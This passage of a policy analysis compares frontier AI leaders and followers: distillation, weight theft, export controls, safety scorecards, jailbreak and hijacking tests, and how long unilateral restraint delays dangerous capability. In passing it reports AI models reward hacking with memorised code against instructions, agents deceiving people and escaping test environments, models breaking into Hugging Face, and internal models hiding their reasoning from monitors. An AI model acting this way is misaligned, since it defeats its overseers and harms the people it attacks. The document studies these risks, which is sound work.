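| 4 | Most standard operations by the most capable state-level attackers |
| 5 | Most of those attackers' top-priority operations |

Some developers have publicly committed to security that can stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders (level 3), while others have made no public commitment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* expects some improvements to be fairly quick, but securing facilities and the hardware supply would probably take years. For now, a determined state may still be able to obtain a model that a leading developer has withheld from its customers.

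### Controls on the routes

American restrictions on chip exports limit what a follower can do with ideas and data, though they do not stop either from spreading. Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation itself requires advanced chips, which makes the restrictions more useful. Reuters describes an opposite effect, in which distillation partly makes up for a lack of chips because a Chinese team can pay once for an American model's solution to a difficult problem and then reuse it in training. Both can be true, because a follower that uses distillation needs less compute but still needs some.

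The US government announced further restrictions on 16 November 2026. Lambert thinks limiting chip sales is far more effective than trying to block distillation, because evading a ban on using a model is much easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips. But followers can still rent chips abroad, and Epoch AI expects China's odds of catching up in chip production to rise over the longer term.

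Identity checks make it harder to open the accounts that distillation needs. Anthropic has tightened them for the student, security-research and start-up programmes that distillers often exploited. It has also restricted access to Claude's reasoning, begun blocking attempts to extract it and banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an attack. These measures inconvenience some legitimate customers, and Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue. If other companies do less, distillers can use their models instead.

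The American agencies recommend that companies share information about suspicious accounts and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. Altered answers would also harm honest customers whom a company wrongly suspected. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026) finds, in an economic model, that a large enough penalty deters distillation completely if companies can detect it reliably. But proxy networks make detection unreliable, and an American penalty may be hard to enforce in China.

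China is considering its own export controls. On 16 October 2026, its commerce ministry proposed a list of 23 AI technologies whose export would need permission, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The draft exempts technology that open-source releases or papers have already made public, and it offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. It would not restrict models that can already be downloaded, but it would let Beijing delay or block future ones.

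### Which routes stay open when a leader withholds a model

| Route | Speed | What the follower gets | Ease of closing | Open if the leader withholds the model? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published research | Immediate to read, months to apply | An idea, often a method | Easy for one leader, hard for the whole field | Only if the leader or someone else publishes |
| News that something works | Immediate | A goal worth pursuing | Hard once the leader announces results | Yes, unless the results stay secret |
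| Staff who move | Days to explain, months to apply | Methods and practical knowledge | Hard, and costly to research | Yes |
| Distillation | Harvesting can start within a day, training takes longer | Data that teaches some skills | Partly possible | Mostly closed for that model, open for others |
| Published weights | As long as a download takes | A finished model | Easy before publication, impossible afterwards | Closed for that model, open for followers' models |
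| Theft of weights | Possibly hours once a thief has access | A finished model | Very hard against capable states | Yes |
| Theft of secrets | Days to years | Designs and methods | Hard | Yes |

Withholding a model has its greatest effect on distillation. MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within a day shows how quickly a public release can help followers. If release were restricted, a distiller would have to get past the vetting or obtain a vetted customer's account. But followers can still learn from a leader's older models and from its competitors' models, and Lambert notes that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts only a temporary setback for companies that rely on distillation, with independent developers suffering more than large technology companies.

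Theft becomes more attractive when a model can't be obtained any other way, so a leader that withholds a model for safety has more reason to protect its weights. The remaining routes spread ideas and methods, which are most useful to a well-funded competitor that can train frontier models itself. One such competitor may be enough to cause a loss of control, so withholding a model protects less against that risk than against misuse. *Calculating how much time restraint buys* estimates how these leaks affect a leader's head start.

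## Comparing the safety practices of followers and leaders

A follower that catches up within months adds less danger if it is as careful as the leaders. The argument against relying on the leaders' caution assumes that some followers are less careful. That assumption is much better supported for misuse than for loss of control.

### Six criteria

A company can publish an excellent safety policy and still release a model that helps anyone who asks, so a single verdict on a developer hides a lot. Six practices are worth comparing separately:

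- testing for dangerous capabilities, before release and ideally during training as well
- a published safety framework, in which the developer says which test results would make it add protections or stop
- safeguards against misuse
- work on misalignment, including research and the monitoring of models that the company uses itself
- outside access, so that independent people can test the models and check the company's claims
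- incident reporting, which means telling governments, other developers or the public when something goes wrong

Safeguards mainly address misuse, and work on misalignment addresses loss of control. The other four help with both. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they usually also specify when the developer will run its tests and who will oversee them. Frameworks are statements of intent, so they are worth little unless companies follow them.

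### Why safeguards fail on open weights

A safeguard that restrains users works only if someone else controls it. The developer controls the safeguards on a closed model, but when people run a model on their own machines, no one other than the user controls them.

| Measure | Closed model | Open-weight model on the user's own machine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained refusals | Work unless the user finds a way around them | The user can remove them |
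| Filters on requests and answers | The developer applies them to everyone | Work only if the user installs them |
| Monitoring and account bans | Possible | Impossible |
| Repairing a weakness | One update protects every user | Old copies stay in use |
| Withdrawing the model | Possible | Impossible |
| Resistance to hijacking | Protects the user | Mostly survives, because the user wants it |

Hijacking means planting instructions in an email or document so that an AI agent reading it will work for the attacker. An honest user has no reason to remove protection against this.

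The developer of an open-weight model can still filter requests on its own service, and businesses that install the model can add filters too. The French developer Mistral released a small filter, Shieldstral, for this purpose. An attacker will not install one, so these safeguards mostly reach people who were not going to misuse the model anyway. A developer can also weaken a dangerous skill before publishing the model, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Every downloaded copy then has that protection, though a skilled user may be able to train the skill back in.

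Openness has safety benefits too. AISI notes that some safety research requires access to the weights, including part of its own.

Safeguards on closed models also fail. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that when the nonprofit FAR.AI tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5, it discovered hundreds of universal jailbreaks. These are inputs that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse, across many subjects. Google is a leading developer, so leaders have this problem too. But Google and xAI can fix their models for every user, which Z.ai cannot do once people have downloaded copies of its model.

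### How followers' models respond to dangerous requests

The most detailed public test of a follower's safeguards is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, downloaded the model and ran it on its own servers. In the safeguard tests, GLM-5.2 had only the refusals Z.ai had trained into it, while the American models were tested as the public gets them, with any filters their developers had added. The comparison fairly represents the choice an attacker faces, but it does not show that Z.ai is worse at training refusals.

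| Test | Design | Result for GLM-5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious hacking requests | 30 requests with a clearly harmful purpose, with and without the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks | Refused most of them either way |
| Writing attacks on software | 10 long tasks of up to 300 turns | Never refused |
| Sensitive biology questions | Private set of questions, with and without jailbreaks | Answered more often and in more detail than American models, but less often than other Chinese models |
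| Hijacking with known attacks | 31 public attacks hidden in emails, calendar events and documents | No attack succeeded |
| Hijacking with tailored attacks | Software that kept searching for a better attack | Held out longer than other open-weight models, but not as long as American closed models |

GLM-5.2 did better than the other Chinese models in both biology and hijacking. Followers differ, and Z.ai seems to have put some effort into safety that its peers had not.

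The second row of the table matters most for misuse, because writing a working attack is much closer to real harm than answering a question about hacking. The biology result is harder to interpret because CAISI measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. CAISI left the model's trained refusals in place throughout, so it regards its results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

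SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, tested GLM-5.2 on tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology (biology with both beneficial and harmful applications), and the model refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it. CAISI, by contrast, found that GLM-5.2 refused most malicious hacking requests. The results probably differ because CAISI's requests stated a harmful purpose, while SaferAI's tasks may not have.

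Claude's refusals also hinder defenders, who often need the same help as attackers. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke in. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos does not think such uses justify publishing dangerous capabilities. He points out that hospitals cannot adapt as quickly as ransomware gangs, which can change their tactics in a week.

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was more capable and apparently no more likely to refuse. Irregular, a security company that also runs tests for OpenAI and Anthropic, gave it 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents. The model had to choose its own route through a network, carry out steps that depended on one another and recover when something failed. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it refused none of the tasks and completed three of the 13 attacks at least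 once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. According to *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, though the two sets of tests were not identical.

Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) that Z.ai had held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to work on the model's safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a study by Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) still found the safeguards weak.

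Some of these testers have an interest in the outcome. CAISI belongs to a government that competes with China, Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and Irregular has leading developers as customers. But CAISI also published results favourable to Z.ai, and testers outside the United States found much the same thing. Safeguards barely hindered AISI's hacking tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although V4-Pro occasionally refused. Anyone who doubts the results can download the models and test them. The testers' interests may affect which models they examine and what they emphasise, but are unlikely to explain the main finding.

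### Testing, frameworks and outside access

The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on 37 indicators for nine companies up to 3 June 2026. A panel of seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas. Each company's overall score is an average on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

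| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Current harms | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | C | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | D- | C- | F | F | D |
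| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | D- | C- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | D | F | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The three leading developers come first in every column, but among the followers, Western companies are not always more careful than Chinese ones. Z.ai and Alibaba did better than Meta, xAI and Mistral on current harms, which covers safety benchmarks, safeguards and real incidents.

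Each Western follower has a different weakness. Meta has published a framework with good analysis of how harm could occur, but the panel considered it inadequate on chemical and biological risks. xAI's framework names nobody with the authority to stop a release, and the panel found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. The panel also cited reports that people had used xAI's Grok to make sexual images of minors. Mistral has no framework, and its executives tend to play down the most serious risks.

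A low grade can mean a company does little or discloses little, and the institute admits it often cannot tell which. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer its survey. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company answered the survey, and another is whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, so a few marks reflect cooperation with the institute or agreement with a political position. The index also leaves out Moonshot, whose Kimi K3.1 Pro was one of the strongest open-weight models by the end of the year.

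The lack of published documents makes Chinese companies particularly hard to judge. Chinese law requires security assessments before a public launch, labels on AI-generated content and refusals of certain requests, with fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover. A company that must satisfy a regulator has less reason to publish voluntary promises. Z.ai also helped Tse and colleagues write their risk-management framework for open-weight models, so the index may be out of date or too harsh in stating that Z.ai has published no framework.

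But legal requirements do not fill the gap. The Future of Life Institute found no binding national rules in China that explicitly address the risks of frontier AI. Graham Webster of Stanford says Chinese rules are aimed more at political content and social stability than at catastrophic hacking or biological misuse. The Chinese government has started to pay more attention to these dangers. The second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which does not bind companies, says more about both open-source models and catastrophic risks than the first did, according to a Carnegie Endowment commentary (2025).

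Voluntary commitments have not filled this gap either. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced commitments for companies to identify dangerous capabilities in advance and plan what to do if a model reached them (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). None of the Chinese companies that signed had fulfilled the commitments by 2025, and compliance was patchy worldwide, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. The state-backed Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that studies AI safety, did more practical work. They published a detailed framework for managing frontier risks, and the lab also published the results of its own tests. Thirteen Chinese companies have signed separate commitments on the safety of AI agents, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. These examples show that Chinese developers are familiar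 with AI safety, though a signature is weak evidence of what a company does.

The leaders also have serious gaps in their safety practices. None of the nine companies had run an uplift study on the flagship model that the panel examined. OpenAI told the institute that outside testers finished their work only after some period of broad internal use, which is where misaligned models are most likely to cause trouble first. Google DeepMind and OpenAI also pay some of their outside testers, which makes the testers less independent. At OpenAI, executives can overrule the safety advisory group.

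Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Anthropic now promises only to consider a pause, depending on what its competitors do, and OpenAI's framework likewise lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors. If the leaders' promises depend on how competitors behave, careless followers add their own risk and give the leaders a reason to take more.

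Outside access is the criterion on which open-weight followers have a real advantage. CAISI did not need Z.ai's permission to test GLM-5.2, and independent researchers can examine the model's internals as well as its answers. CAISI depended on the leaders for access to their models, and they let it test versions without the usual filters to measure what the models could do. But outsiders can download an open-weight model only after publication, when it is too late to stop the release. A leader that gives testers access before release can still act on what they find.

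### Work on misalignment

Refusal rates are weak evidence of whether a model is misaligned, because a model can pursue aims of its own even if it refuses every criminal request. A model that refuses nothing may be doing exactly what its user wants. OpenAI's public models refuse more than GLM-5.2 does, but OpenAI also trained the models that broke into Hugging Face.

Some of Irregular's tests of GLM-5.3 bear more directly on misalignment. The company planted flaws in open-source software and asked the model to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had used code it remembered from training. This broke no rule, but it meant that the model might have been recognising a change to the code instead of discovering a flaw. In separate tests, Irregular told the model not to write out code from memory. GLM-5.3 repeatedly did so anyway and used the code to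 reach correct answers, which Irregular considers a form of reward hacking.

This result should worry anyone who plans to let the model work unsupervised. However, it is not evidence of a gap, because Irregular had also seen closed models use remembered code and reported no comparison of how often they do so after being told not to.

Reuters has counted at least 20 studies and evaluations in which AI agents running on Chinese models deceived people, concealed failures or tried to get around restrictions. Without a similar count for American models, this does not show that Chinese models are worse. Reuters also found no evidence that these agents had escaped their operators' control on their own, as some agents at American companies had. Kimi K3 may be an exception, depending on whether getting out of its test environment counts as an escape.

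The leaders do much more visible research on misalignment than the followers, but their grades are only slightly better. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind got a D, and every other company got an F. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan for avoiding loss of control "sensible but entirely inadequate". The institute stopped collecting evidence in early June, before OpenAI discovered the Hugging Face intrusion, so the grades do not reflect the year's most serious known case of misalignment.

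Chinese monitoring suggests that preventing loss of control is a problem for the whole field. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* describes how Concordia AI tracks models from 15 developers around the world, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, for hacking, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, the monitoring report for the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. A leader with more researchers may find a solution sooner, but nobody has yet shown that its current models are less misaligned than a follower's.

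### Incident reporting

Leaders have a better record than followers of reporting incidents and misuse, partly because they have more to report. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their own incidents from summer 2026. Meta, a follower, did the same, but an outside security firm revealed Kimi K3's escape. OpenAI also regularly publishes reports on people it has caught misusing its models, which developers of open-weight models cannot do for downloaded copies.

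Employees are another source of warnings. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published their whistleblowing policies. A good policy does not guarantee good treatment, and the panel criticised OpenAI over an allegation that it had fired an employee in retaliation. The panel criticised Meta more harshly for enforcing an agreement that stops a former employee from criticising the company. It found no policies or reported cases of retaliation at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. The lack of reports could mean that no retaliation has happened or that nobody has felt able to speak.

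### Where the gap is well shown

The gap between leaders and followers is clearest in safeguards against misuse of open-weight models. Testers in three countries found that these models help with tasks that some leading models refuse. Even if open-weight models refused every such task, the gap would remain, because users can remove the refusals. There is less evidence of a gap for closed followers such as xAI, and FAR.AI's results do not show a difference between xAI and Google.

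Followers are also well documented to publish less than leaders about their testing and safety frameworks, but this partly reflects what they disclose rather than what they do. For example, Z.ai published no results of its own on GLM-5.2's hacking skills or safeguards, but it may still have measured them. Followers also seem to report incidents less, though the evidence is weaker. On outside access, each group has an advantage at a different stage.

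On this evidence, the formula for the chance of at least one catastrophe should give an open-weight follower a higher probability of contributing to misuse than a leader with an equally capable model. The illustrative figures of 0.1% and 2% assumed a twentyfold difference, and none of these studies can confirm or refute a number like that. The leaders clearly publish more research on misalignment, but there is no good evidence that their systems behave better. For loss of control, it is therefore more reasonable to start with the same probability for any two developers whose systems are equally capable, and to change it only when tests of the systems themselves show a difference.

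## Calculating how much time restraint buys

If a leader and its nearest rival are about equally likely to lose control of the same kind of system, the leader's restraint mainly delays the first such system. Simple arithmetic gives an upper limit on that delay.

### The delay formulas

Suppose a leading developer stops just short of a capability threshold, and its nearest follower is L months behind. If the followers work independently of the leader, stopping delays the first crossing by at most L months. The delay is shorter if the leader resumes early, or if its customers and investors move to a follower and speed up its work.

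Followers are not fully independent, because they learn from the leader's results, its former staff and its models' outputs. Suppose a share c of their speed depends on the leader's continuing progress. When the leader stops, they advance at 1 − c of their former speed, so the remaining work takes

L / (1 − c)

With L = 5 months and c = 0.4, the follower would arrive after 5 / 0.6, or about 8 months. With c = 0.8, it would arrive after 25 months, and a follower that could only copy would never arrive.

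Nobody has measured c, and it probably isn't constant. Followers can keep learning from what the leader has already released. If that material keeps them at full speed for two months, the remaining three months of work take five, for a total of seven months instead of eight. A rival with its own research programme also depends on the leader much less than a company that relies on distillation does.

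A leader can slow down without stopping. If it would reach the threshold in 12 months at full speed, and the next developer is five months behind, it can take up to 17 months without being overtaken. It could therefore work at about 70% of full speed and still arrive first. This again delays the threshold by at most five months.

### Whose lag counts

L is the lag of the nearest developer that does not join in. For the first arrival of a capability, that developer is usually another leading company rather than the maker of an open-weight model. The table uses public scores from October 2026, when two companies shared first place on Epoch AI's index and Google was about two and a half months behind. It assumes that followers are independent.

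| Who stops | Who arrives first | Longest delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One of the two leaders | The other leader | About zero |
| Both leaders | Google | About 2.5 months |
| Both leaders and Google | Another closed follower or an open-weight developer | Perhaps 4 to 6 months |

Unreleased models could change all of these figures. Even so, each additional company that holds back can add more time than the first gained by holding back alone.

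In the summer of 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities, while Anthropic said its own most capable models did not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Weeks later, Anthropic released models that intervened 85% less often in medical and biology questions, as Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports. Many of those interventions may have been needless, so the change doesn't prove Anthropic was taking more risk. Still, customers who could not get Astra could use another leading developer's models.

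For misuse with downloaded models, the open-weight follower does set L.

### Stopping, withholding and internal-only use

The formulas apply to a leader that stops training. Other forms of restraint delay different things.

| Form of restraint | When the capability first exists | When outsiders can use it | Leader's advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stopping training | Up to L/(1 − c) months later | When a follower offers it | Shrinks |
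| Withholding release, with little internal use | No delay | When a follower offers it | Roughly unchanged at first |
| Internal-only use | No delay | When a follower offers it | May grow |

All three can delay misuse by the public, but only stopping delays the dangers of training and running the system. Internal-only use may bring the next threshold closer, because the company can use the model to build its successor. For example, Anthropic does not plan to release its exploratory model, Model 2, but its staff use it heavily for coding, long-running tasks and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

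Mills found that people inside and outside Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to reserve all future frontier models for internal use. Under one version, the companies would sell products for business, science and mathematics without giving customers the underlying model. Mills's sources also said that the strongest internal models had been difficult or impossible to contain in tests, and that some hid their reasoning or wrote misleading accounts of it for the people monitoring them. A company that relies on such a model in-house may therefore be unable to control it.

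Neither company's reply to Mills rules out internal-only use, though Anthropic said it might hold back even to its own disadvantage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, explains that internal use can be dangerous because a misaligned model used heavily at an AI company could interfere with the training of its successors and with the evidence about their safety.

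### What the months are worth for misaligned AI

Time only helps against misaligned AI if safety researchers can do enough with it. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes five situations, ordered from most to least political will to deal with the problem.

- **Plan A:** Strong international cooperation allows about ten years of safety work and a slow, controlled increase in capability.
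- **Plan B:** The US government secures a lead of one to three years.
- **Plan C:** A leading company spends its own lead of two to nine months on misalignment.
- **Plan D:** The company as a whole does little, but a small team inside it has some compute for safety work.
- **Plan E:** Almost nobody makes a dedicated effort, so the priority is to create the political will.

Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. These are one researcher's judgements, and time accounts for only part of the difference, because a world able to agree on Plan A would also be more careful in other ways.

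The delays calculated above fall within Plan C's range, with two and a half months near the bottom and the eight months from L = 5 and c = 0.4 near the top. No plausible delay by a single company is long enough for Plan B.

Plan C ends with what Greenblatt calls a handoff, in which people entrust further safety work to AI systems, possibly in a hurried and improvised way. The company can use its lead only once, so it has to decide when to do so. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* suggests that the company should usually keep going until its systems are just capable enough for the handoff and then pause. The company would accept some risk of losing control before the pause in exchange for more time to make the handoff safe. The argument assumes the company can control its systems until then, which Mills's sources would dispute.

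Anthropic's chief executive also thinks time has become more valuable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because models were too weak to show the failures researchers needed to study. Current models do show them, and he believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), speaking for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks making the risk very small would take many years. The two disagree about how hard alignment is, and there is no agreed way to settle that, but both want far more time than one company's lead can provide.

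### How a rival limits the safety a lead can buy

A leader may not be able to spend its whole lead on safety, because a rival can try to overtake it by being careless. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a race, in which the first powerful AI is decisive and each team can skimp on precautions to finish sooner.

In a simple version with two teams, the winner's level of safety, s, ranges from 0 to 1 and equals the chance that its AI does not cause a disaster. A team gives up one unit of progress for each unit of safety, and the leader starts Δ units ahead. The rival values a disaster at 0, its own safe victory at 1, and the leader's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between the teams.

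1. The leader chooses a level of safety s.
2. To overtake, the rival must choose a level just below s − Δ. Its expected value is then about s − Δ.
3. If the rival stays behind, its expected value is s(1 − e).
4. It therefore has no reason to overtake as long as s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

If the advantage is 0.2 and enmity is at its maximum of 1, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.4, the same advantage allows a level of 0.5. With enmity at 0.2 or below, the leader can be completely safe. Reducing hostility between developers can therefore improve safety as much as lengthening the lead.

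*Racing to the precipice* also finds that more teams can make a disaster more likely, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, it finds that the danger can grow when teams know more about one another's progress. In the two-team version, this happens because a rival that sees a small gap knows exactly how much safety to give up to close it. This added danger is a drawback of publishing capability results.

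The model leaves out a great deal, including that companies fear lawsuits and regulators as well as losing the race, that some safety work improves the product, and that the first powerful system may not decide the outcome. If rivals still have a chance after that system arrives, they have less reason to take risks to build it first.

### What small delays have achieved

In late November 2026, Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its latest model, which its chief executive said he might extend if progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory by January. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes a delay in releasing the model, while ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) describes a delay in training it. Only a delay in training would postpone the danger of loss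 of control.

A six-week delay would gain little time. Lifland treats it as a pause in pre-training while other research continues, and uses a computer model of AI progress to estimate that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Most progress would continue because researchers could spend the six weeks improving methods and post-training.

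A waiting period looks more effective. Under this rule, a company cannot use a significantly more capable model to help develop later ones until a set time has passed. Anthropic has committed to trying 14 days, and its chief executive proposes that the law require 60 to 90. Lifland's estimates are medians with wide uncertainty and assume the rule applies throughout the period of rapid progress.

| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
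| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The delays add up because developers wait before using each new model to help build the next. If only one company waits, though, the first arrival anywhere is delayed by at most L/(1 − c) months.

These measures may cost a company less than it fears. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on the news of its delay. Investors might react very differently to a six-month pause.

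### GPT-2's staged release

GPT-2 is an early example of how a follower can cut short a developer's decision to withhold a model. OpenAI announced the language model in February 2019 but published only a small version. According to The Blaze, it warned that people could use the full model to mass-produce propaganda or misleading text. OpenAI then published larger versions in stages and released the full 1.5-billion-parameter model in November.

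OpenAI held back its full model for nine months, but the public went without a comparable one for only about six. In August, two recent Brown University graduates published their own model of the same size, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. The independent follower determined L, as the basic formula predicts.

Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced in June that he had also copied the model and planned to publish it. After discussing the decision with others, he kept it private to avoid undermining a norm of caution. OpenAI's restraint had influenced Leahy, but it took only one other follower to end the delay.

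The case is weak evidence about whether the delay reduced harm. OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, which could mean that the delay had helped or that the model was never very dangerous. Two people could also afford to copy that model, whereas copying a frontier model now takes a large company.

### What leaders promise if rivals are less careful

In its first safety framework, in 2023, Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The company dropped that promise in February 2026. An executive said unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

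The current version, 3.4, took effect in July 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from more ambitious measures that Anthropic recommends for the whole industry but does not promise to follow alone. Its commitments about competitors mostly concern "highly capable" models, those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or that dramatically accelerate AI progress.

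| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
| --- | --- |
| It has, or will soon have, such a model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it stops believing it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed their precautions, and delay as needed until it can |
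| A competitor has a clearly better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The first promise lasts only as long as the lead does, so it can buy at most L. With two companies tied at the frontier, Anthropic would also struggle to find clear evidence that nobody else was close. The table has no commitment for the case that matters most here, a careless rival that is close. Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider pausing in cases the commitments do not cover.

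Anthropic must justify going ahead. If it relies on the argument that its models add little to the danger from other companies' models, it must publish an analysis of the competition and of the benefits of continuing. If that argument plays a major role, its board and a separate oversight trust must both approve. These rules make the decision more visible but don't require restraint. Anthropic also plans a policy on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports.

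OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 is less specific, but warns that one company's security measures are worth much less to society if others do not adopt them. All three companies have thus left themselves room to do less when a rival does less, as the two-team race model predicts.

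### Delay or relocation

Critics of unilateral restraint think it mainly shifts the danger to less careful developers. Anthropic argues in its policy that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer could no longer do safety research at the frontier. A rival can step in quickly. In early 2026, Anthropic refused the US Defense Department's terms for military use on safety grounds, and OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks hours later, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, so the work did not necessarily go to a less careful company.

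The relocation argument is strongest if the first arrival is decisive and the next developer is clearly worse. If a leader's system had a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival's had a 5% chance, giving up first place would gain a few months but add three percentage points of risk. But nobody has shown that the leaders' systems are less misaligned than their rivals'. If the first arrival is not decisive, the world will eventually face the rival's 5% risk whether or not the leader goes first, unless the leader uses its system to defend against the rival's.

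People who favour restraint reply that the leader also influences how fast and how carefully the others work. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, partly agrees, writing that being ahead accelerates the whole field, which implies that c is above zero. He still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He prefers to stay ahead and draw others towards better practices, for example by asking recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them.

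Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company racing to lead makes the others race too, and says Amodei admits that a company can set an example from second place. This objection is strong because if the example works almost as well from slightly behind, a leader can slow down without giving up much influence.

Restraint might also make agreements possible. Lifland's group would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that leaders of other large AI companies supported a slowdown after Amodei called for one in September 2026. However, the Hugging Face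 intrusion had alarmed all of them that summer, so they may have been responding to it and not to one another.

Future events could help settle the dispute. The view that restraint moves development to less cautious companies would look more likely if a leader stopped and the next developer reached the same capability after the usual lag, released it with weaker safeguards and won over the leader's customers. Rivals citing the leader's pause as a reason to speed up would also count against restraint.

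The case for restraint would be stronger if followers slowed down after a leader did. If a follower's score had been rising by 14 points a year and then rose by only 10, that would suggest a c of about 0.3, unless a chip shortage or some other change explained the fall. It would be even better evidence if rivals matched the leader's delay, particularly if they committed to it in writing. Anthropic's decision in January offers an early test. If it extends its delay and the other leaders train comparable models on their original schedules, its restraint will have gained very little time.

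## Judging whether stronger AI can defend against weaker dangerous AI

A lead of a few months would be worth much more if a leading developer could use it to protect everyone else. Ideally, its systems would find weaknesses, build defenses and contain dangerous AI before followers' models could do serious damage. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner gives the example of using a GPT-6-level model to stop attacks by GPT-5-level models. She thinks this can work to some extent in some cases, but not as a whole strategy.

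For the hope to come true, four things must hold:

1. The defending system is better than the dangerous one at the task that matters, whatever their general scores.
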